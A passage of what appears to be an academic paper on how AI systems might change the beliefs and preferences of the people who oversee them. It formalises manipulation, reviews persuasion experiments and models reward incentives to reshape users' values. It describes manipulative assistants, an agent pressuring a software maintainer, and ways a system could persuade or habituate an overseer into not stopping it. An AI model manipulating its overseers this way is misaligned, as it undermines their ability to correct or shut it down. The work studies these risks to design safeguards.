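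A weaker condition may fit such systems better. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* counts it as manipulation when someone deliberately steers a person towards an outcome but neglects to consider how the means may affect that person. It credits this idea to the philosopher Michael Klenk's account of "careless influence". A system trained to keep people engaged, without regard to how, is closer to this than to a schemer who hides what they are doing. But even careless influence involves aiming at an outcome, and habituation may happen without such an aim.

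A specification could drop intention and forbid A to cause the change. E_A flip is not quite suitable for this, because E_A is true of anything that would have happened anyway. Adding Bonnet and colleagues' requirement that the effect was not inevitable fixes this, and their clause about what the influencer knows can be left out. The resulting rule would forbid habituation whether or not A intended it. It would also forbid the ordinary effects of working with someone for a long time, which change what people care about in ways they often welcome.

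Another limitation of all these definitions is that they require A's choice to guarantee its effect, whatever others do. Influence on people is rarely that reliable, since an overseer who accepts an appeal could usually have refused it. An appeal that wins over seven overseers in ten therefore satisfies none of the formulas, even in the seven cases where it works. A specification would need probabilities to forbid influence that only makes a changed preference more likely, and none of these logics of action contain them.

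## What experiments on AI influence measure

The definitions in logics of action count only influence that is certain to work, whereas experiments measure how often influence works. Recent studies found that conversations with AI systems change what people say they support, what they choose and how they spend small sums of money. The studies provide much less evidence on whether the systems changed anyone's preference order, because new beliefs could explain most of the measured outcomes equally well.

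### Three ways to get the same answer

Suppose an investigator asks H "How much do you want the system stopped?" before and after a conversation with A, and the answer falls. Most of the experiments use numerical scales, so the following invented example does too. Let a stopped system be worth 0 to H, a sound running system 20 and a faulty running system −60, which agrees with H's original ranking. Let p be the probability that H assigns to a fault, and c whatever H would lose by stopping the system. H's wish to stop it is then

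W = 60p − 20(1 − p) − c

W is the harm H expects to avoid, minus the benefit H expects to give up, minus the cost c. At first p is 0.8 and c is 0, so W is 44. Each of the three kinds of influence can reduce W to −4, and H then slightly prefers to let the system run.

| What A changes | H's wish to stop (W) | Probability of a fault | Wish to stop if certain of a fault, at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
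| Nothing | 44 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Beliefs: a fault now seems unlikely | −4 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Preference order: a faulty running system is now worth 0 | −4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pressure: stopping now costs H 48 | −4 | 0.8 | 60 |

The answers to the investigator's question fit several explanations equally well, and asking more people the same question does not help. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The last two columns show two further questions that would help: how likely H thinks a fault is, and "If you were certain it was faulty, would you want it stopped?"

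In the four-world model, the conditional question removes the two sound worlds, leaving one stopped world and one running world to compare, so the answer depends only on the preference order. H still answers yes after the true report or the misleading selection, but not after ♯¬s or ⇑¬s. A second question, about a system that is certainly sound, covers the other two worlds. The answer would show, for example, whether H had accepted a colleague's "Stop it" so completely that H would now stop even a sound system.

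The question has to add "at no cost to you" to rule out pressure. The answer also depends on what H takes "faulty" to mean. If A has convinced H that the fault only distorts the colours on a display, H may answer no while still being ready to stop a system with a dangerous fault. Describing the fault by its effects is safer, for instance "if you were certain that it deletes one record in ten". If H has trusted A for months, they may also not predict well how they would react to a fault. A drill that shows H convincing signs of a fault would test the same comparison through behaviour.

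People who are asked the conditional question twice may repeat their first answer just to be consistent. An experiment can avoid this by assigning people at random to talk either with A or with a system that discusses something neutral, and asking the question only afterwards. The difference between the groups is then the average effect of A. It does not show which individuals changed, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

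### Attitudes and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations in total. In the first experiment, participants in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

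Across the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation, compared with 4.7 points for randomly recruited laypeople and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and their effect rose to 9.7 points after coaching with the AI system that had beaten them. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

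A rating of a policy combines beliefs and preferences, as W does. Someone may come to support a new tax because they now think it will raise more money, or because they now care more about the people it would help. Hackenburg and colleagues found signs that information produced much of the persuasive effect. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

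This makes belief-driven change the more likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out direct change. Hackenburg and colleagues note that each claim might add a little, that people might treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or that more claims might raise the chance of including an argument the listener is receptive to. In the first two cases, the listener acquires a belief about the policy or the case for it. In the third, the successful argument could change what the listener cares about.

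The beliefs need not have been true. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A listener who cannot tell which claims are false is unlikely to notice when a selection of true claims is misleading.

The AI's effect in this group also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months. Any lasting change in preference orders must therefore have been small on average, at least as far as these ratings reflect it. The ratings would look the same whether people had forgotten the arguments or lost a newly acquired preference. A temporary effect may still be enough if the AI needs to win over an overseer only for the hour in which stopping the system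 would have mattered.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, which again suggests a change in beliefs. But participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms in the questionnaire, including stirring emotions and making them expect to regret not giving. Stirred emotions might change how much someone cares about the children, while expected regret makes keeping the money less appealing and so resembles pressure. The donations alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. About four and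 a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Choices with a goal fixed in advance

Telling people what they are trying to achieve makes a change in their choices easier to interpret. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did this in a randomised trial with 233 participants. Each participant read three scenarios about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated all four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some assistants tried to help, while others had a hidden instruction to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option. Some of the latter also had a list of psychological tactics.

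The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice. A "negative shift" meant moving from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. In the emotional scenarios, this happened in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 41.5% when it also had the list of tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In the financial scenarios, the results section gives 61.4%, 59.6% and 28.3%. (The abstract has 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one.)

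Sabour and colleagues describe these results as shifts in preference, but the financial scenarios mostly seem to measure mistaken beliefs. Each scenario stated what a hypothetical buyer needed and could afford, so a participant who switched to a product that probably did not exist had most likely misjudged it. A switch to an over-equipped product beyond the buyer's budget is harder to interpret, since participants may have come to want the extra features themselves.

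The emotional scenarios leave more room for direct change. Participants chose how to respond to low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend or criticism at work, and the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. They may have come to believe that venting would help, or venting may have become more appealing without any change in belief. In these scenarios, the assistant with the list of tactics used "pleasure induction" in 45.8% of its replies, which need not convey anything about the options. One could separate the two explanations by asking participants, "If you were certain that venting would leave the conflict unresolved, would you still choose it?"

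Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used a similar before-and-after design on a larger scale. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 on a question of public policy, finance or health, then either talked with the model or read cards that favoured one side, and rated the question again. In one version the model was told to use manipulative tactics. In another it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive.

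The table shows how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards. The percentages come from the paper's counts for the model with only a hidden goal.

| Subject | What participants rated | Crossed after talking with the model | Crossed after reading the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | support for a policy | 46% | 31% |
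| Finance | division of money between a safe fund and a risky one | 62% | 35% |
| Health | preference between two food supplements | 41% | 46% |

The researchers call this outcome "belief change" but define it as a change in "internal belief or preference", so it combines the two by design. How clearly it shows which one changed depends on the question. The initial financial question asked how to divide the money to maximise profit over five years. Because the goal was fixed, most changes probably reflect new beliefs about the funds. The health question involved a conflict between values. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for most users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. Participants who switched to the fast tablet may have come to think grogginess was less likely, or to mind it less.

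Since the cards also argued for one side, the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided reading. In health, the conversation added nothing unless the model had instructions to manipulate, in which case 55% of people crossed the midpoint. The paper also measured behaviour. In finance, 60% of those who talked with the model that had only a hidden goal staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health, neither version of the model had a significant effect on behaviour.

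There is less evidence about pressure. Of the tactics that the Google DeepMind researchers looked for in the policy conversations, appeals to guilt are the closest to pressure, because they make one of the options uncomfortable to choose. People who encountered these appeals were less likely to move towards the model's position, but this was only a correlation, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a real software maintainer, who refused. The pressure did not change the maintainer's choice, but it may still have changed what they wanted.

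### Value judgements in real conversations

In laboratory studies, researchers choose the AI system's goal and the topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with the assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation so the researchers did not have to read private messages. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale.

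Their classification comes closer than the experiments to separating beliefs from wants. They illustrate it with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might instead lead them, without their noticing, to the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. They would still have the facts right, but their value judgement would not be authentically theirs. Or the assistant might draft a public comment for them that fails to express their position.

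The first case is belief-driven change, and the second resembles direct preference change. In the third, the person's beliefs and preferences stay the same, and only the action taken on their behalf is wrong. The classification has no separate category for pressure, which can appear in any of its categories.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, for example whether a user handed moral judgements over to the assistant. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgements was rarer. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none.

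The researchers warn against reading this as evidence that none occurred. Their method relies on users recognising the harm within the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. The four worlds show why this is a particular problem for detecting changes in what people want. An overseer who has accepted ⇑¬s ranks a faulty running system above a stopped one, and so has no reason to regret leaving it running. Regret would appear only if the change were partial or wore off, so the method is least able to detect changes of preference that are complete and lasting.

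Users' approval does not help either. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation did.

### From voters and shoppers to trained overseers

None of these studies tested people trained to oversee AI systems. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were experts, but their task was to persuade, so the results do not show how well they would have resisted persuasion. Knowledge of the subject seems to offer some protection, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The 5.4-point advantage is still substantial, but it does not measure how far the AI moved the well-informed participants' views.

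Overseers also know that the system may be trying to influence them, whereas most participants had little reason to suspect it. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 13.2% of participants who talked with the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, and 28.9% did so when the assistant had the list of tactics. A trained overseer would presumably notice such signs more often, but these figures do not show whether noticing a hidden motive is enough to resist the influence.

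Effect sizes do not transfer easily even between groups of ordinary users. In Google DeepMind's experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either of the other two countries showed a significant difference, and results in one subject did not predict results in another. It would be unwise to apply a percentage from a study of food supplements to engineers who review a faulty system. An average shift is also of little use for predicting a decision with a threshold. If A reduces H's wish to stop it from 44 to 30, H still presses the button, but if the wish starts at 10, the same reduction leads H to leave A running.

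The finding about the amount of information probably applies best to overseers, who also have limited time to check what they read. A system that answers every concern with several hundred words of plausible claims could overwhelm even a reviewer who knows the subject well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, limiting the AI to short, slow messages reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The same restriction might help an overseer, but the system would still be persuasive, since the restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters.

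The studies provide almost no evidence about habituation. The experiments used single conversations or a short series of them, and Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, but an overseer may work with the same system for months. An organisation could collect some evidence by asking new overseers which described faults would make them stop the system, and asking again at intervals. To reduce the influence of earlier answers, it could vary the faults, or compare experienced overseers with similar people who have just started. If experienced overseers agree with newcomers about how likely and how harmful a fault is, but would tolerate it more often even if stopping the system had no downside for them, their preferences have probably changed.

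## Legitimate preference change and tests of endorsement

An experienced overseer who tolerates a fault that would alarm a newcomer may have lost a standard worth keeping or outgrown a needless worry. A trainee surgeon may also stop minding something, such as the sight of blood that made them feel faint a year earlier. Most trainees would have asked for that change, but a rule against every direct preference change would forbid it. An obvious way to tell whether a change is welcome is to ask the person concerned, but they may answer differently before and after it.

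### Three conditions on an upgrade

To ask H about a change of preference, we need worlds that settle what H ends up wanting. Van Benthem and Liu's models do not include such worlds, so the following construction is new. Let n stand for "H ends up not minding the fault". Upgrades never alter the truth of an atom, so n has to describe a whole course of events and not H's attitude at one moment. Suppose H knows that A is faulty and at first ranks the remaining four worlds like this:

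running-unbothered ≺ running-bothered ≺ stopped-unbothered ≺ stopped-bothered

H's first priority is that a faulty system stops, and H's second is to keep minding faults. H also expects to act on whatever H ends up wanting. So the most plausible world where n is true is running-unbothered, and the most plausible world where n is false is stopped-bothered.

As before, Pφ means "H prefers φ to not-φ", and [u]φ means "φ is true after the upgrade u". If u is the upgrade that leads to n, there are three conditions one might impose on it:

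- Earlier approval: Pn, evaluated before the upgrade.
- Later approval: [u]Pn.
- Joint approval: Pn ∧ [u]Pn.

Applying any of these tests to real people requires telling a changed preference from an unsteady answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people in three to five sessions, over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to settle on simpler rules as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. If an overseer gives different answers about the same fault in January and June, an investigator should first find out how often that overseer's answers vary from day to day.

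### An upgrade that produces its own approval

Later approval has an intuitive appeal, because people often understand a change better once they have lived through it. The trouble is that the upgrade may also change the ranking that H uses to judge it. In the four worlds, this happens as follows:

1. Before A says anything, H compares running-unbothered with stopped-bothered and ranks stopped-bothered higher. Pn is false, so H disapproves of the change.
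2. H accepts A's appeal to let it run as the radical upgrade ⇑¬s. The ranking becomes stopped-unbothered ≺ stopped-bothered ≺ running-unbothered ≺ running-bothered. Pn is now true, because H wants A to run and expects that only an unbothered H will let it.
3. We can tighten the test by holding fixed whether A runs. H then still disapproves, since "bothered" ranks above "unbothered" among both the running and the stopped worlds. H lets A run but would rather be someone who minds.
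4. A praises overseers who have stopped fretting, and H accepts this as ⇑n. The ranking becomes stopped-bothered ≺ running-bothered ≺ stopped-unbothered ≺ running-unbothered. H now approves on the tightened test as well.

The last step works whatever H's ranking was, because ⇑n puts every n-world above every other world. For all three liftings, this gives

[⇑n]Pn ↔ En ∧ E¬n

where E means "in some world". The right-hand side requires only that H could end up either way. Later approval of ⇑n therefore carries no information about H's former values or about the merits of the change. A more lenient test, which asks only that H not object afterwards, is even easier to pass. The suggestion ♯n deletes every preference for a not-n world over an n-world, and no objection can remain.

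Asking H whether H approves of approving only moves the problem up a level, because a further upgrade can change that approval too. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, want recommender systems to respect people's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences). But they grant that a recommender could set out to change the meta-preferences first, and thereby "legitimately" change the preferences.

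*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday version. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about health instead. She eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

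The influence can also build up gradually. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser whose reward in each round is the user's approval, which depends partly on the quality of the message and partly on the influence the adviser already has. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, which adds no influence, or a flattering and slightly less useful one, which increases it. With influence and patience both measured from 0 to 1, an adviser with patience 0.6 keeps flattering until its influence reaches one third, and one with patience 0.9 continues until it reaches eight ninths. After that, the adviser may give only helpful answers, but the approval it receives still reflects the influence it gained earlier.

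The later self's opinion still has some value. If H objects to the upgrade afterwards, the objection deserves weight because the upgrade did not lead H to approve of it. Later disapproval is therefore better evidence against a change than later approval is evidence for it.

### When present views have a veto

The main reason to prefer this condition is that an upgrade cannot create its own prior approval, because Pn refers to the ranking before the upgrade. Its drawback is clearest when H's present views are wrong.

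In the moral argument example, A gives H a sound case for letting A run despite the fault. Suppose H has thought only about the harm the fault does to the company, and A argues that H also owes something to patients who depend on the service. H already knew about the patients but had not counted them. Before hearing the argument, H ranks running-unbothered last and so disapproves of reaching that outcome. A rule that requires earlier approval would forbid A to present the argument, whether or not it is sound. The rule would also forbid most moral learning, because people who hold a mistaken view usually think that giving it up would be a mistake.

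Carroll and colleagues give a similar example about therapy. A user called Charlie at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimises for what he wanted at the start may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

A defender of earlier approval could reply that H can approve of a kind of change in advance without approving of its result. Many people, for example, want to be persuaded by sound arguments, whatever the conclusion. Moral learning would then count as legitimate, but H's ranking does not show which arguments are sound, so somebody still has to determine whether a given conversation persuaded H by sound argument.

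### Requiring both

Joint approval blocks the four-step route above, since Pn was false at the start. It does not remove the veto, because any change that fails earlier approval also fails joint approval. It allows changes like the surgeon's, or that of an overseer who regards their own alarm at harmless warnings as a phobia and is glad to lose it. These people rank losing the reaction above whatever it used to make them do.

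Joint approval also does not fully escape circularity if A can proceed in small steps. Suppose a fault deletes some number of records in every thousand. Whatever number H currently tolerates, H would ideally tolerate one more, and likes other levels less the further they are from that ideal. A move from zero to one then has H's approval before and after, and so does each further step up to ten. But the H who tolerated no deletions would have preferred staying at zero to moving to ten. Comparing every later standard with the original one would prevent this drift, but H's initial opinions would then permanently take precedence over anything H learned later.

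Earlier approval, whether alone or as part of joint approval, is also only as reliable as H's beliefs about what the change will lead to. If A describes the change as "becoming less anxious" and H does not foresee that it will lead H to let a dangerous system run, H may approve of n and still be appalled by its consequences.

### Rewards that depend on a changeable person

Carroll and colleagues study the same conflict between earlier and later selves in the framework that AI developers use to train systems by reward. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system chooses an action in each state, a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

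A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a variable, θ, for the person's state. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can receive different scores under different values of θ. The transition rule covers θ as well as s, so an action can change the standard by which the person judges the system. Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" and let it include preferences, beliefs and emotions. This makes the model general, but a true report and a bare appeal can then both appear as a change in θ. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to treat a change of belief as a change of reward function, and say that separating the two would require further value judgements.

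A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every θ that the person could reach. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the content at 100.

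Suppose we score each step by Bob's opinion at that moment. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of N steps scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100N − 200. Doing nothing scores 10N. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0, but over three steps, showing him the theories scores higher, 100 to 30. The system then has an incentive to turn Bob into someone he did not want to become, because he gives higher scores once he has changed.

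### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count. The table shows what each implies for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, whose case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one.

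| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each step | influence | leave alone |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | influence | influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | leave alone | influence |
| Natural shifts reward | the person's as it would have been without the system | leave alone | influence |
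| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each step, if the system leaves the course of θ unchanged | leave alone | leave alone |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, with no regard for later steps | leave alone | influence |
| Privileged reward | that of one θ chosen as correct | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | that of every θ the person could reach | leave alone | leave alone |

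Final reward corresponds to later approval. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the standard training of language models on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them, and note that such training may reward flattery. Initial reward, which corresponds to earlier approval, protects natural Bob. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system acts to keep him one, even if chance later returns him to his natural state. Earlier approval can also be too permissive, as in Derek's case, where it commits him to a life he will not want.

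ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") comes closest to joint approval. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reachable θ. ParetoUD selects the unambiguously desirable policies for which no other such policy is better under some θ and at least as good under all the others. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because by natural Bob's standards each conspiracy theory scores 110 less than doing nothing.

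The correspondence with approval is loose, because the rewards score what the system does and not which θ the person ends up with. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can only indirectly represent people's views about being influenced.

The two notions that leave both Bob and Derek alone are hard to use elsewhere. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want to be nudged while she is tired, but when she is energised she favours being nudged even at tired times. Under both notions, the best policy is never to nudge her. Carroll and colleagues list the best policies for five examples, and the ParetoUD policy intervenes in only one. In that example, the system makes a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks as much water as he originally wanted to, and Carroll and colleagues are unsure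 whether this is acceptable.

They conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. ParetoUD's definition creates a further drawback for an overseer. A state counts as reachable if any policy could bring it about, so if a system could turn H into a fanatic, the fanatic gets a veto over what the system may do for H. A more persuasive system makes more states reachable, which makes it harder for any policy except inaction to pass.

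Carroll and colleagues point out that Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Yet many people think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no rule based only on the states, rewards and transitions can treat both cases correctly. The rule would also have to include whatever distinguishes the cases, which might be whether what Bob comes to believe is true, the value of exercise, or the means of influence.

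### Limits on the size of a change

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD is too conservative and that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. They say ParetoUD is conservative because inaction leaves the reward function unchanged. But under Carroll and colleagues' definition, inaction is unambiguously desirable because it is as good as itself, and people's preferences may well change while the system does nothing. Inaction can also fail the rest of ParetoUD if another policy is better for one θ and worse for none.

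Kanwal and Tran propose letting a system pursue a person's well-being subject to several constraints. One of them, "reflective endorsement", limits how dissatisfied people may be when they look back from their final preferences. On its own, it has the same weakness as later approval, because a system could satisfy it by changing those final preferences. Another constraint, "bounded influence", may compensate for this. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap between them at time t, Δ(t), must never exceed a maximum, δ, and the sum of all the gaps must stay within a budget, B.

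They present the limit δ as a way to control the speed of change, but the formula bounds the distance from the baseline, however quickly the person got there. A sudden change passes if it stays below δ, while a slow drift fails once it exceeds δ, which is an advantage for habituation. The drawback of the budget is that a lasting change uses some of it at every step. A gap of 0.1 over a hundred steps uses as much of the budget as a gap of 1 over ten, so a good argument that H never forgets uses more of it than a piece of flattery that wears off in an hour. The formula also compares averages, so if θ is a number, a system equally likely to make H stricter or more lenient could register no influence.

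Kanwal and Tran intend their constraints as a sketch and do not specify how to measure preferences or set the limits. They concede that a baseline without intervention may be wrong for people whose preferences already do harm, for example because of addiction. Limits on the size of preference changes can contain the damage from bad influence, but they do not distinguish large improvements from large corruptions.

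### How the change came about

On other accounts, the legitimacy of a preference change depends on the process that produced it. Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite on this point, defends a procedural view of legitimate value change, based on how far people determined the process themselves and whether they could slow, halt or redirect it along the way. She compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs. Both end up with the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy has to lie in the process. A recommender system feeds the third person videos about jazz until they are obsessed, which Ammann regards as an unclear case. She presents her view as a starting point, not a complete theory.

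The philosopher John Christman's historical account of autonomy is also based on how a desire developed. In its early form, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In Christman's later work, the test is instead whether people would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected on how they acquired it. Both versions cover changes that nobody noticed at the time.

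Ashton and Franklin start from what people want to happen to their preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they did not, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. People also have preferences about what causes a change, which Ashton and Franklin call "preference-change preferences". For instance, most people welcome self-development and object to manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would affect a user's preferences, it should ask for consent before showing the item, much as film ratings warn viewers.

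In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalise a recommender for causing preference shifts outside a range of "safe" shifts, such as those that would have occurred without it. Ashton and Franklin object that users welcome some of the shifts a recommender causes, and that identifying these requires asking about meta-preferences.

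The circularity argument applies only partly to process tests, because a later upgrade cannot change whether H was free to leave the conversation. But these tests also rely on approval in places. Christman's test depends on the person's reaction to the history, and an upgrade might have changed that reaction. His condition on reflection should rule this out, but anyone applying it must identify which influences inhibit reflection, and cannot rely on the word of the person they may have affected.

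### The sound moral argument

Suppose A's argument about the patients convinces H. The change passes the test of later approval but fails the tests of earlier and joint approval. It doesn't violate a rule against false beliefs, since H knew all the facts beforehand. Kanwal and Tran restrict their rule on beliefs to factual error and explicitly exclude moral disagreement.

Sharma and colleagues had to make this distinction when they told their rating model how to recognise distorted value judgements. They exempt cases where users adjust their values after a factual misunderstanding is cleared up, and cases where the AI helps users discover values they already held. H's change might fit the second exemption if H had always cared about patients but had overlooked how this bears on the decision. If H has acquired a new concern, the rating model has to classify the change as "genuine learning"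 or "inappropriate adoption", which is the question at issue.

The change does better on the process tests. It meets Ammann's conditions if H chose to listen, could have stopped at any point and was free to look for objections. It passes Christman's test if H can review the conversation and still accept what it led to, and Ashton and Franklin's test if H wants arguments to be able to change their mind. This favourable result seems right when the argument is sound.

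However, an unsound argument that H finds equally convincing also passes, because none of these tests requires the argument to be sound. A free and reflective person can still be wrong. In ordinary life we accept this so that people can think for themselves, and they can correct their mistakes later. But an overseer who changes their mind about the fault after a week may be unable to undo what the faulty system did in that week. A legitimate change of view is therefore weaker grounds for leaving A running than for most private decisions.

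A's reason for choosing this argument also matters. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) takes philosophy as the model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy, and contrasts it with rhetoric, which serves practical aims whether or not it helps people find the truth. A system that presents only the moral considerations in favour of its own continued running can give a wrong overall impression even if each argument is sound, as the misleading selection of facts did.

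H could ask A for the strongest argument on the other side, or have someone with no stake in the outcome present both sides. A sound argument is just as sound when somebody else presents it. If the case for running persuades people only when A makes it, then something other than the argument is probably persuading them.

### Slow habituation

Habituation gives H no argument to examine. Part of it may come from H's own choices. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. Each day that H lets A run could therefore make letting it run slightly more attractive to H. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a similar loop in recommender systems, which steer what people do to serve the platform and so gradually change what people like.

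After some months H no longer minds the fault. H may also have stopped wishing to mind it, in which case the change has later approval. It lacks earlier approval if H, when new to the job, would have been dismayed at the prospect. Habituation to a dangerous fault differs in this respect from the surgeon's habituation to blood, although the psychological process may be much the same. The earlier self's opinion seems more trustworthy here than it was for the moral argument, because nothing happened in between that would give H a reason to think differently.

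Ammann's test is harder to apply. H could have halted the process at any time, for instance by rereading the safety rules each month, but did not know there was a process to halt. If the ability to stop is enough, then habituation is legitimate, and so is almost any influence too slow to notice. It seems better to require that H could have noticed the change with ordinary attention. An organisation that already periodically asks its overseers which faults they would act on can help them notice by showing them their earlier answers.

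Such a record also gives a practical way to ask Christman's question. An overseer who rereads their old answers may be shocked at how far they have drifted, or may explain that experience has shown the fault to be less harmful than they feared. The second response points to a change of belief, which the organisation can check against the incident log. But an H who has also accepted ⇑n may just think they used to be too anxious, so a colleague who has not worked with A should read the record too. This safeguard weakens if everyone in the field uses similar systems, because the whole population may have drifted and the colleague may be as tolerant of the fault as H. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern about changing preferences from single users to whole populations.

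Ashton and Franklin's proposal of consent works better for habituation than for the moral argument. A would more or less have to present the argument to tell H what it will do and let H judge whether to accept that. A supervisor can predict habituation from the experience of other overseers and describe it without causing it, for example by saying, "Most people in this job stop noticing this fault after about six months." A new overseer who hears this can accept the change, or ask for reminders, drills or a transfer before it sets in.

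## Rational ability: control that the overseer would choose to use

Reminders and drills help most when H would otherwise let a faulty A run. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ stopped does not distinguish those situations from others. Li and colleagues add preferences to the games of alternating-time logic and count only strategies that a player's own preferences do not rule out. They do not discuss AI oversight, so the overseer's games below are new.

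### Preferences over courses of events

In these games, a course of events is an infinite sequence of states, each of which follows from the previous one by some combination of moves. In every state w, each player has a ranking ≼_w of all the courses that start there. The ranking must be transitive and compare every pair of courses, but it can differ between states.

One strategy dominates another in w if it leads to a course that the player strictly prefers in w, whatever strategies the other players follow. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two cars at a crossing, each of which can move or wait. Both drivers want to get across and, above all, to avoid a collision. At first, waiting does not dominate moving, because a driver who moves gets across if the other car waits. Once the other car has crossed, moving dominates the strategy of waiting forever.

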